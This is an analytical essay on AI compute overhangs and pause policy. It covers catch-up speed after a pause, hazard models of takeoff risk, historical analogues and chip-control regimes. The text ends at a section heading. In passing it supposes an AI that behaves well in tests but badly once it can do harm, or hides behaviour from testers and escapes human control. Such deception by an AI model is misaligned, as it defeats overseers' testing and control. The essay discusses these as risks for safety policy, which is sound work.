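Developers can use some parts of an overhang much faster than others. They can apply a finished algorithm in their next training run, but they may wait years for a new data centre. Epoch AI has estimated how this wait grows with investment. A company can rent chips worth less than $30 million almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry may need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait.

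Some companies build faster than this. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. The much larger sites listed in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, and Epoch AI's current figure for sites of this size is 2.1 years.

These delays matter most if construction stops during the pause. If it continues, new data centres will already be running existing models for customers when the pause ends. A developer could then switch many of those chips to training without building anything. It would lose the income from those customers, and it could not easily combine chips owned by different companies or located on different continents. Even so, switching chips would enlarge a training run much faster than ordering new ones. Strong demand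 for existing models therefore makes an overhang both larger and quicker to use.

The LessWrong essay proposes comparing the time developers need to use up the overhang with the length of the takeoff they would otherwise have had. If a slow takeoff would have lasted two years, and developers also need two years to use up the overhang, the pause has not shortened the takeoff. Much takeoff time would be lost only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the essay considers unlikely.

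### Returning to the old path or resuming the old pace

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes two simplified models of what happens when a pause ends. In the first, developers return to the path progress would have followed without the pause as soon as the government lets them. In the second, they resume at their old pace from where they stopped. Suppose AI would have gained one unit of capability a year from 2027, but a three-year pause stops all progress. In the first model, AI jumps by three units in 2030. In the second, it gains one unit over the following year and stays three years behind permanently.

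Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere between the two, and suggested narrowing it down by asking how much weaker a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, compute was the main thing missing, and developers with enough chips could jump ahead. If it would have been much worse, developers also needed the methods and experience gained in the years between.

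Stein-Perlman believed that experience with smaller training runs helps with larger ones, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 the year before. AI progress also leads to more progress, because better models earn money, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so a full return to the old path is less likely than it first appears. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, don't create an overhang because they leave developers with no unused stock to draw on.

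A recent economic model gives a rough idea of the middle ground. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has capability *F* rise at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

where *K* is the developer's compute, *x* is the share it uses for research on capability, and φ(*F*) measures how much the current models help with that research. The exponent ε determines how much faster research goes when it has more compute. If ε is one half, four times the compute makes research twice as fast. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed.

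Suppose a pause stops all progress for a year just as takeoff begins, while compute keeps growing. The developer then starts with four times the compute and does research twice as fast at every stage. With ε at one half, the equation gives a takeoff of about 11 months. After a three-year pause, takeoff would last less than 4 months. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold chips does now, takeoff after a one-year pause would last nearly 13 months.

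In Hadshar and Lintz's trade, the year of delay shortens the takeoff by almost 7 months, so *r* is a little over one half, close to what one of their readers guessed in 2023. The takeoff ends in month 23 instead of month 18 without the pause, but people have less time to respond once it begins. All these figures assume that more compute speeds up every part of research and that nothing slows the growth of compute during the pause.

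*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar model to a joint pause by two rival countries. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up. After both sides have complied for two years, it would need 5.74 months.

The most dramatic recent estimate concerns a plan that stops software progress but lets hardware grow. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, points out that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast.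 If the agreement failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

The result depends heavily on the fivefold figure. With ε at one half, a tenfold increase in compute speeds up research only about threefold, so the growth to 2040 would make research 100 times as fast instead of about 600. Both figures also leave out steps that take a fixed time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gave the example of an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. More compute lets researchers run many such experiments at once, but they still have to wait a week to learn from the first batch. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to find ways around nearly every such delay, without time to test whether those workarounds worked.

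Forethought suggests the reverse, which is to stop building chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Less compute would then be available if the agreement failed. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

### When scaling early makes the overhang smaller

As Gloor argued, scaling early can slow a later takeoff only if advanced AI arrives after the ramp-up of spending. Suppose the most any developer will ever pay for a training run is $100 billion. If AGI arrives when the largest run costs $10 billion, developers can still increase their spending tenfold, but if it arrives long after somebody has paid the full $100 billion, nobody can cause a jump by suddenly spending more.

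*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism side of the same debate, models this with a simple calculation. In the model, capability depends on investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff starts when the three combined reach a fixed level. A developer who spends more therefore reaches that level with less efficient hardware and software. This leaves a smaller spending overhang but more room to improve hardware and software, and AI systems can improve software very quickly.

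Larger training runs also give a developer more AI researchers at the start of takeoff, because the computers that trained a model can run copies of it as soon as training ends. In the takeoff model, developers who use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff raise its maximum speed by about 10 per cent. When the takeoff model includes the additional AI researchers, the maximum speed more than doubles. If spending would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway, scaling early does not change the maximum speed and gives researchers more time with capable models.

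The post reflects only 33 hours of work and uses several arbitrarily chosen numbers, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. One reader objected that the spending overhang doubles every couple of years as chip production expands, so developers who use it early give it less time to grow. The same model also gives a reason against some pauses. If governments stop software research while investment continues, AI systems will have more software improvements left to find during takeoff.

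Spending had not clearly reached its ceiling by 2026. The global total was getting close, since Epoch AI expected yearly capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Faster growth would require AI to speed up the whole economy. But individual developers could still grow by taking a larger share of the chips. In one illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. If AGI arrives during this ramp-up, scaling early will not have removed the spending overhang.

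Altman's plans made his argument harder to defend. In early 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion from investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to build more AI chips. A journalist who covered AI objected on LessWrong that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. If a shortage of chips keeps a takeoff slow, making far more chips should speed it up.

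Defenders replied that chips form an overhang only while they are idle. If developers use each new chip as soon as they get it, they can watch capability rise in small steps. This is a reasonable answer for the compute that developers could add to training before AGI, but not for the older kind of overhang. Once AGI exists, its developer can run more copies of it on the additional chips, whether or not those chips were idle before.

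Another participant pointed out that speeding up *everything* cannot make a takeoff slower. If a century of technological progress happened overnight, AGI might arrive the next day. If everybody on Earth slept for 20 years and then carried on, the takeoff would be as fast as before, only later. Acceleration can slow a takeoff only if something else limits AI in the meantime, and many people who expect today's methods to lead to AGI think that limit is the supply of chips. On that view, a developer who wants a slow takeoff should not try to expand it.

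### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have made sudden jumps after interruptions. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), a survey by Jeffrey Heninger, looked for such jumps in 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced in sudden leaps and in a second dataset of 135 entries, most of which record how a product's cost and output changed over the years. Heninger examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend followed by a pause, rapid growth and a return to the trend. To count, the pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the technology's main input had to keep improving during it. Heninger also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

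The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, progress did not really resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily once jet airliners entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people had put serious money into the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and the jump would have been smaller.

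A graph of optical cable capacity looked even more like an overhang, but growth had paused because engineers needed three new inventions at once to build the next generation of cables. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Prohibition in the United States was a better test, because it banned the production of alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more productive. Heninger found no usable figures on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

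In the comments, a reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The treaty limited battleship construction until it ended in 1936. Aircraft kept improving in those years, and the United States then built warships very quickly. The reader calculated that the country had about 7 aircraft carriers before World War II and built about 61 during it, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a large one.

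Heninger at first found something like an overhang in the total tonnage of the American navy, and possibly the Italian navy, but not in the navies of the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded Heninger that the data were unreliable, with some figures wrong by a factor of ten. The writer also argued that the Americans had built so many carriers because they were at war, and would have done so in any war with Japan. The treaty therefore probably did not cause the surge. The case still illustrates how fast a country can build when rivalry suddenly makes it willing to spend, and an AI pause might end with the same kind of rivalry.

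Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause, though an overhang remained plausible. One reason was that investors and skilled workers leave a field when a ban ends the excitement around it. Another was that AI companies buy a large share of the chips they use, so chips would improve more slowly during a pause. Cars built for speed records, by contrast, accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines improved just as fast without it.

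The survey is better evidence against a complete and lasting return to the old trend than against a brief jump. Very few of the technologies had stopped for an outside reason while their main input kept improving, so there were few chances to see an overhang. AI also differs from most of them because the largest chip buyers would stay in business under a cap on training and keep buying chips to run existing models. They could switch those chips to training much faster than a shipyard can build a carrier.

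AI's own history includes a large overhang of another kind. According to Newman, before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Developers also had vast amounts of digital text to train on. The industry began to use up this reserve once investors saw what language models could do, and Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022 to the spring of 2026. It took that long because companies had to redesign chips, build data centres and find customers. When a cap on training runs ended, much of that work would already be done.

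## Whether catching up quickly is more dangerous than steady progress

Developers who already have chips and data centres when a restriction ends could make up lost progress faster than they would have made it without the restriction. The second premise is that this speed is the harmful part of an overhang. But developers pass through the same levels of capability at either speed, so a defender of the premise needs to explain why doing so in eleven months is worse than in eighteen.

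### Fast progress and the chance to correct mistakes

One reason to think catching up quickly is more dangerous is that feedback is central to alignment, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Researchers build a model, watch how it behaves, correct what goes wrong and apply what they have learned to the next one. In a fast takeoff, capability changes so much between rounds that a correction may come too late or no longer work. Belrose thought fast takeoffs accounted for almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, and that even a slightly jumpy takeoff was much riskier than a smooth one.

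Suppose a laboratory needs two months to find a fault, correct it and check the correction. An 18-month takeoff leaves time for nine rounds. If a one-year pause shortens the takeoff to 11 months, as in Gan's equation, there is time for only five.

Belrose also expected feedback to suffer during a pause, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and mostly did theory and small experiments that in Belrose's view achieved little. Belrose expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become entrenched because nobody could test them.

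That history is a weak guide to a pause in late 2026, because researchers would keep the capable models they already have, and researchers in the 2010s had none. The argument about the takeoff has held up better, but it applies only to faults that appear while people can still correct them. If a model behaves well in every test but badly once it has the chance to do serious harm, nine rounds of testing may reveal no more than five would.

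The argument also assumes that the pause ends before AGI arrives. If governments capped training compute just below the level AGI would need, developers might still reach AGI through better algorithms while the cap was in force. AGI would then arrive without a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

### State hazard and step hazard

To judge how much danger a faster takeoff adds, it helps to separate the danger of having a powerful model from the danger of building the next one. Counting rounds of testing does not measure the added danger.

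In Gan's model, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the *hazard* is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the *cumulative hazard*, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

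*State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. A model in use may act against its developer's intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer people use it. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a more capable model, whose behaviour nobody has seen yet. This danger depends on how far capability rises. In a talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) gave the example of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

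If developers double their speed, they spend half as long at each level and face half the state hazard. They still take the same steps, so the total step hazard, as Gan defines it, stays the same. In this accounting, speed alone never increases the danger, and a slower path is more dangerous unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

Gan's scenario, with compute doubling every six months and an 18-month takeoff at full speed, fills in the rest as follows:

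1. Half of the developer's compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers.
2. Takeoff starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better models speed up research, so the developer covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.
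3. The probability of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard. Three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range.

These inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the even split between the two hazards is Gan's assumption. The growth of compute is extrapolated from a past trend. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. The scenario is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but not for determining how dangerous a real takeoff would be.

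### A pause that teaches nothing

Suppose the developer stops improving its models for *n* months and learns nothing about safety in that time. Compute keeps growing, and afterwards the developer devotes the usual share of it to capability research. The cumulative hazard then changes by

Δ*H* = *n* × *h*(*F*₀) − ∫ *h*(*F*) × *s*(*F*) d*F*

where *F*₀ is the capability of the model during the pause, *h* is the state hazard at each level, and *s* is the time the developer saves at that level, in months per unit of capability. The integral runs over all the levels above *F*₀. The first term is the danger of waiting with the current model. The second is the danger the developer avoids by spending less time with each of the later, more dangerous ones. Step hazard does not appear because the developer takes the same steps in both cases.

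After a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, the developer crosses the first levels twice as fast as it would have without the pause. The advantage shrinks to about a third by the last level, because without the pause the developer's compute would also have grown by then. The first model is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds just 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, while catching up removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A starting probability of 10 per cent would fall to about 9.

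In this case catching up quickly is safer than returning to the old pace. A developer that resumed at its old pace would face the extra 0.028 with nothing to offset it, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to nearly 76 per cent.

The result also depends on when the pause starts, because developers who wait longer are left with a more dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, the two terms cancel for a pause that starts at month 12.8, when each is about 0.27, and pauses that start later raise the risk. If the 12-month pause began at month 16, the probability of catastrophe under the same formula would be about 89 per cent.

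A steady slowdown is worse than an early pause if nobody learns anything. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of the developer's compute, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. The rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the developer spends longer with the dangerous models as well as the safer ones.

### When speed adds danger of its own

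These results depend on Gan's assumption that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. If developers advance twice as fast, the danger per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total danger does not change. People who worry about an overhang would reject this assumption.

More generally, suppose the step hazard per month is *c* × *v*^*p*, where *v* is the speed of progress and *c* and *p* are constants. Crossing a distance *D* in capability takes *D*/*v* months, so the total step hazard is

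*c* × *v*^*p* × *D*/*v* = *cD* × *v*^(*p* − 1)

If *p* is 1, the total does not depend on speed, and Gan's result holds. Doubling the speed doubles the total if *p* is 2 and quadruples it if *p* is 3. If *p* is less than 1, faster progress reduces the total.

This formula comes from the economics of growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) used it to study whether faster technological progress makes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster more likely. In their interpretation, the exponent *p* is greater than 1 if two risky experiments are more dangerous when done at the same time than when done one after another.

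There are good reasons to think this could be true of AI. If a company trains two new models in the time it used to take to train one, the same testers have half as long for each. Two unfamiliar models may also interact in ways that neither would alone. A fast catch-up may also coincide with a race. Karnofsky warned in *We're Not Ready* that the end of a partial pause could bring progress "much faster than the default" and a more intense international race, which would tempt companies to skip tests. Belrose's argument about feedback, that each step is riskier when researchers have had less time to learn from the last one, also implies an exponent above 1.

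Changing *p* from 1 to 2 in Gan's scenario, while keeping the full-speed danger the same, reverses the result. The 12-month pause at the start still removes some state hazard, but the faster catch-up adds about 0.29 of step hazard. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 78 per cent. The break-even value of *p* is about 1.6.

The exponent matters more when the pause is longer. After a three-year pause in which nobody learned anything, the probability of catastrophe would be about 62 per cent if *p* were 1 and about 95 per cent if it were 2. Two people who agree about everything except this exponent could therefore disagree about whether a large overhang is disastrous or harmless.

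When *p* is greater than 1, there is a safest speed, because going slower means more time with dangerous models and going faster makes each step riskier. If *p* is 2, the state and step hazards are equal at that speed. Gan assumes they are equal at full speed, so full speed would be the safest pace in that scenario if nobody learned anything. This result depends on the assumed split, and the safest speed would be slower if most of the danger came from taking steps.

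A newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. Its abstract describes the growth rate that minimises risk as "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, this rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

The newsletter concludes that pausing only increases the time people are exposed to danger. This is true of a permanent halt, since even a small constant hazard eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain, but it doesn't follow for a temporary pause. In Gan's scenario, a year of waiting at the start adds less than one percentage point to the risk, and a modest improvement in safety could outweigh that.

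Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason why fast progress may be safer than the exponent suggests. Faster growth makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Once a society is making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total step hazard as long as *p* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1). Here *β* measures how strongly the hazard responds to these sacrifices, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With the values in the paper's main simulation, *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5.

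This higher threshold probably does not apply to a sudden catch-up in AI. It assumes that governments respond immediately and as well as they can, but a catch-up may last only months. It also assumes that the same safety effort protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many biology laboratories are running. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and much AI safety work is like the equipment, since testers have to examine each new model separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their treatment of step hazard, which they call transition risk, is "in no sense a thorough study".

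They also describe a case in which acceleration is disastrous even without any step hazard. The danger grows with technology, but protective measures improve with time regardless of technology, reducing the danger by a factor of (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 2, and the world has a reasonable chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

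This example counts more heavily against scaling early, which brings capabilities forward, than against catching up after a pause. A catch-up speeds up AI without speeding up the protection, which seems to support the fear of an overhang, but it does not normally make any capability arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. In Gan's scenario, the final level still arrives five months late. Protective measures that improve with calendar time therefore have more time before each level of capability arrives, even though the levels then come in quick succession.

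### What changes if safety research continues

A pause in which nobody learns anything is an extreme case. Gan also considers pauses during which safety research continues, and assumes that what researchers learn protects against every later model. At the usual share of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the developer moves its capability research compute into safety research, compute for safety rises elevenfold, but knowledge grows only a little over twice as fast because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

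If the developer afterwards returns to its old pace, a short pause is worth taking when

*m* × *R* > *w*

where *m* is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, *R* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of waiting for a month with the current model. At the start of takeoff, *m* × *R* is about 0.119 and *w* is about 0.002, so an extra month is worth far more than it costs. By month 15.9 the balance turns negative, because the current model is already dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

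The table compares two ways of resuming after a 12-month pause at the start. The rows with *p* = 1 follow Gan's assumptions, and the others change only the exponent. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in every row.

| During the pause | Exponent *p* | Developer returns to its old pace | Developer catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety research | 1 | 76% | 70% |
| No safety research | 2 | 76% | 78% |
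| Research compute moves to safety | 1 | 15% | 20% |
| Research compute moves to safety | 2 | 15% | 24% |

Once safety research works, catching up is worse than returning to the old pace even if *p* is 1, because safety researchers keep learning during the takeoff and catching up gives them 11 months to do so instead of 18. This argument is close to Belrose's point about feedback, and it holds even if rushed steps are no more dangerous in themselves. Returning to the old pace would mean holding some compute back from capability research, as in Gan's policy of learning first and then replaying the original path.

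But the speed of the catch-up matters much less than what happens during the pause. In the last row, catching up adds nine percentage points to the risk, while the pause as a whole removes more than fifty. Someone who accepted these numbers would want to prevent a fast catch-up, but would still prefer a pause followed by one to no pause.

These numbers are unreliable because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan chose the 8.3 per cent to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. The large benefit of the pause therefore comes mostly from assuming that extra time for safety is very useful. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If *p* is 2 and research is only a tenth as productive, the pause would still lower the probability of catastrophe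 slightly, to about 72 per cent.

Gan also tests Belrose's worry that research on weak models achieves little. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works by then, the best time for the pause moves from the start to month 9.2. The later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Waiting for better models helps a little in this case, provided developers do stop in time.

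### Evidence that could settle the exponent

AI companies could learn something about *p* by comparing periods in which capability rose by the same amount at different speeds. Suppose outside testers find 10 serious faults after an advance that took six months. After a similar advance that took three months, they should find about 10 if *p* is 1, about 14 if *p* is 1.5, and about 20 if *p* is 2. The same testers would have to examine both sets of models for the same length of time, because a company in a hurry may notice fewer of its own faults.

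The danger of catching up quickly also depends on how long testing takes. If extra compute and AI assistants let companies speed up safety testing as much as model development, *p* could stay close to 1. But if some tests need months of use by real people, a fast catch-up will put models into service before anyone knows the results.

The dates of incidents could help separate state hazard from step hazard. Incidents that cluster in the first weeks after a release suggest step hazard, where the danger comes from the model being new, while a steady rate of incidents, adjusted for usage, suggests state hazard, where the danger comes from having the model at all. A quick catch-up shortens the time spent with each model, but this reduces the danger less when more of it comes from steps.

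A developer could measure the value of safety research by keeping one model unchanged for several months and recording how far its rate of serious failures falls as researchers work on it. Applying the same safeguards to the next model would show how much of the improvement carries over. Gan considers this evidence the most important missing input because it would show how much safety a given delay can add.

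All of this evidence would come from faults that people survived. An AI might escape human control through a rare failure with no smaller version to count beforehand, or it might hide the relevant behaviour from its testers. The exponent estimated from ordinary faults could then be near 1 even if the catastrophic risk rose much faster with speed.

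## Controlling and monitoring chips

The third premise requires that governments can stop developers from moving many chips into frontier work at once when a restriction ends. Governments would need the political will to adopt and keep such controls, and the controls would also have to work.

### Why compute can be governed

A researcher can carry an algorithm across a border in their head, but a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. Scher and colleagues add that China has its own emerging supply chain, so not all chip production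 passes through this bottleneck.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Researchers usually measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and count a newer chip as several H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a small building, but it draws about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that size.

Compute is easy to count, too. A training run takes roughly

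*T* = *C* / (*N* × *u*)

seconds, where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *N* is the number of chips and *u* is the number of useful operations each chip does per second. On Scher and colleagues' somewhat optimistic assumptions, *u* is about 10^15 for an H100, so 10,000 of them would take about 117 days to do 10^26 operations. A regulator can do this sum before a run starts and check it afterwards, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives as a reason for basing rules on compute. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it.

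Outsiders already make such counts without any power to inspect. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equal to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. Its *Our latest work* puts shipments of Broadcom's TPUs alone at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

### Three aims of chip controls

Governments could use chip controls to limit production so that no overhang forms, to keep existing chips out of frontier training, or to detect a breach early enough to respond.

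The case against accelerating AI development allows for a compute overhang, so it depends mostly on keeping existing chips out of frontier training. Detecting violations early also matters, because a rule will not restrain determined people if they can break it unnoticed. Limits on chip production are not essential, but they would make every other failure less dangerous by leaving fewer chips to misuse.

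Most of the overhang would be in data centres with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would hold less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, so missing it would hardly change how much of the overhang governments controlled. The site could still be large enough to train a dangerous model.

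### A control regime, step by step

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed plan, a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. In an earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three of them (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rate the readiness of individual measures as "high" if they face no technological obstacle, "medium" if they need significant work, and "low" if they lack even a working prototype. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal controls. They say it needs all three. All these writers want governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have a reason to find the controls feasible, but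 they are open about which parts do not yet exist.

The draft agreement first sets up a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments have 120 days to give an international technical body the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, and must update the list at least every 90 days. Owners need approval to move chips and must request it at least 14 days ahead. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction.

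Barnett and colleagues rated tracking shipments through manufacturers as "high". Making sure that chips stay at their registered locations is harder. A trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among the methods that governments do not yet use to enforce export controls but could introduce with existing technology. Barnett and colleagues rated secure location tracking built into the chips themselves as "low".

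Governments also have to find chips that companies bought before the register existed. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Smaller ones are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of many ordinary commercial buildings, and a site with 100 has almost no distinctive features visible from outside. Electricity records, building permits, sales documents and whistleblowers can help, but small sites leave less evidence of every kind.

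Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Inspectors need to know what the chips in declared data centres are doing. Under the draft, companies can keep serving customers with existing models but cannot do large training runs. Companies declare their workloads. Inspectors compare the declarations with power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that the results match. They can also restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch the chips off.

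Some of these checks exist only as research prototypes that inspectors could not use across millions of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, including recordings in which training was hidden within ordinary customer work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster, even when the countries involved do not trust each other's chips.

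Remote monitoring is also some way off. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably evade it by exploiting security flaws in current chips. They cite an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, after which manufacturers would still need to build new chips or modify old ones. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

Training limits are easy to write down, and the European Union's AI Act already contains one that triggers extra duties. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones alone. It also bans more than 10^23 operations of further training on existing models. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Pause Button proposal sets its limit at 10^25, while Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would ban only runs above 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI limit.

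Inspection is routine in other fields, such as the nuclear industry. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. AI data centres would need similarly constant monitoring. By the formula above, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so an inspector who visited every three months could arrive long after it had ended. Records might still reveal the breach, but only after the model had been trained.

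As a last resort, governments could halt chip production. The draft agreement closes only the factories whose output inspectors cannot track. It also allows the United States and China to limit annual production, so that nobody can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. Barnett and colleagues describe a complete moratorium on new AI chips, which rival countries could check for themselves using satellite images and electricity data. The paper rates a verifiable factory shutdown as "high". It suggests that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if the chips needed to build it do not exist yet. That was uncertain in 2025 and is more doubtful after another year of rapid growth in compute.

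The table separates what people can already do from what researchers are still developing and what exists only on paper.

| Step | Exists now | Prototype or partly developed | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Shipment records and export controls | Location checks by signal delay | A worldwide register with approval of transfers |
| Locating data centres | Satellite images, permits and sales records | Software that searches satellite images | Joint searches under an international agreement |
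| Checking workloads | Cloud companies' usage records and power monitoring | Checks on electric current and network traffic | Secure meters in every chip |
| Limiting training | Legal thresholds that trigger extra duties | Capability tests for adjusting a threshold | A worldwide ban above a threshold |
| Inspecting | Inspections of nuclear and other sensitive sites | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | International inspectors in AI data centres |
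| Halting production | Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Inspections of chip factories | Production limits or a moratorium |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reached a similar result for 20 mechanisms. Most of those that are ready provide monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those most needed to verify a treaty, such as meters and off-switches built into chips, still require research. But its list of usable methods also includes physical inspection, so governments that wanted to keep known chips out of frontier training could begin with resident inspectors and cut the power wherever they were unsure. This would be expensive and intrusive and would interrupt services that customers rely on. Better technology would mainly allow more of the chips to keep running.

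### How fast a fixed limit loses force

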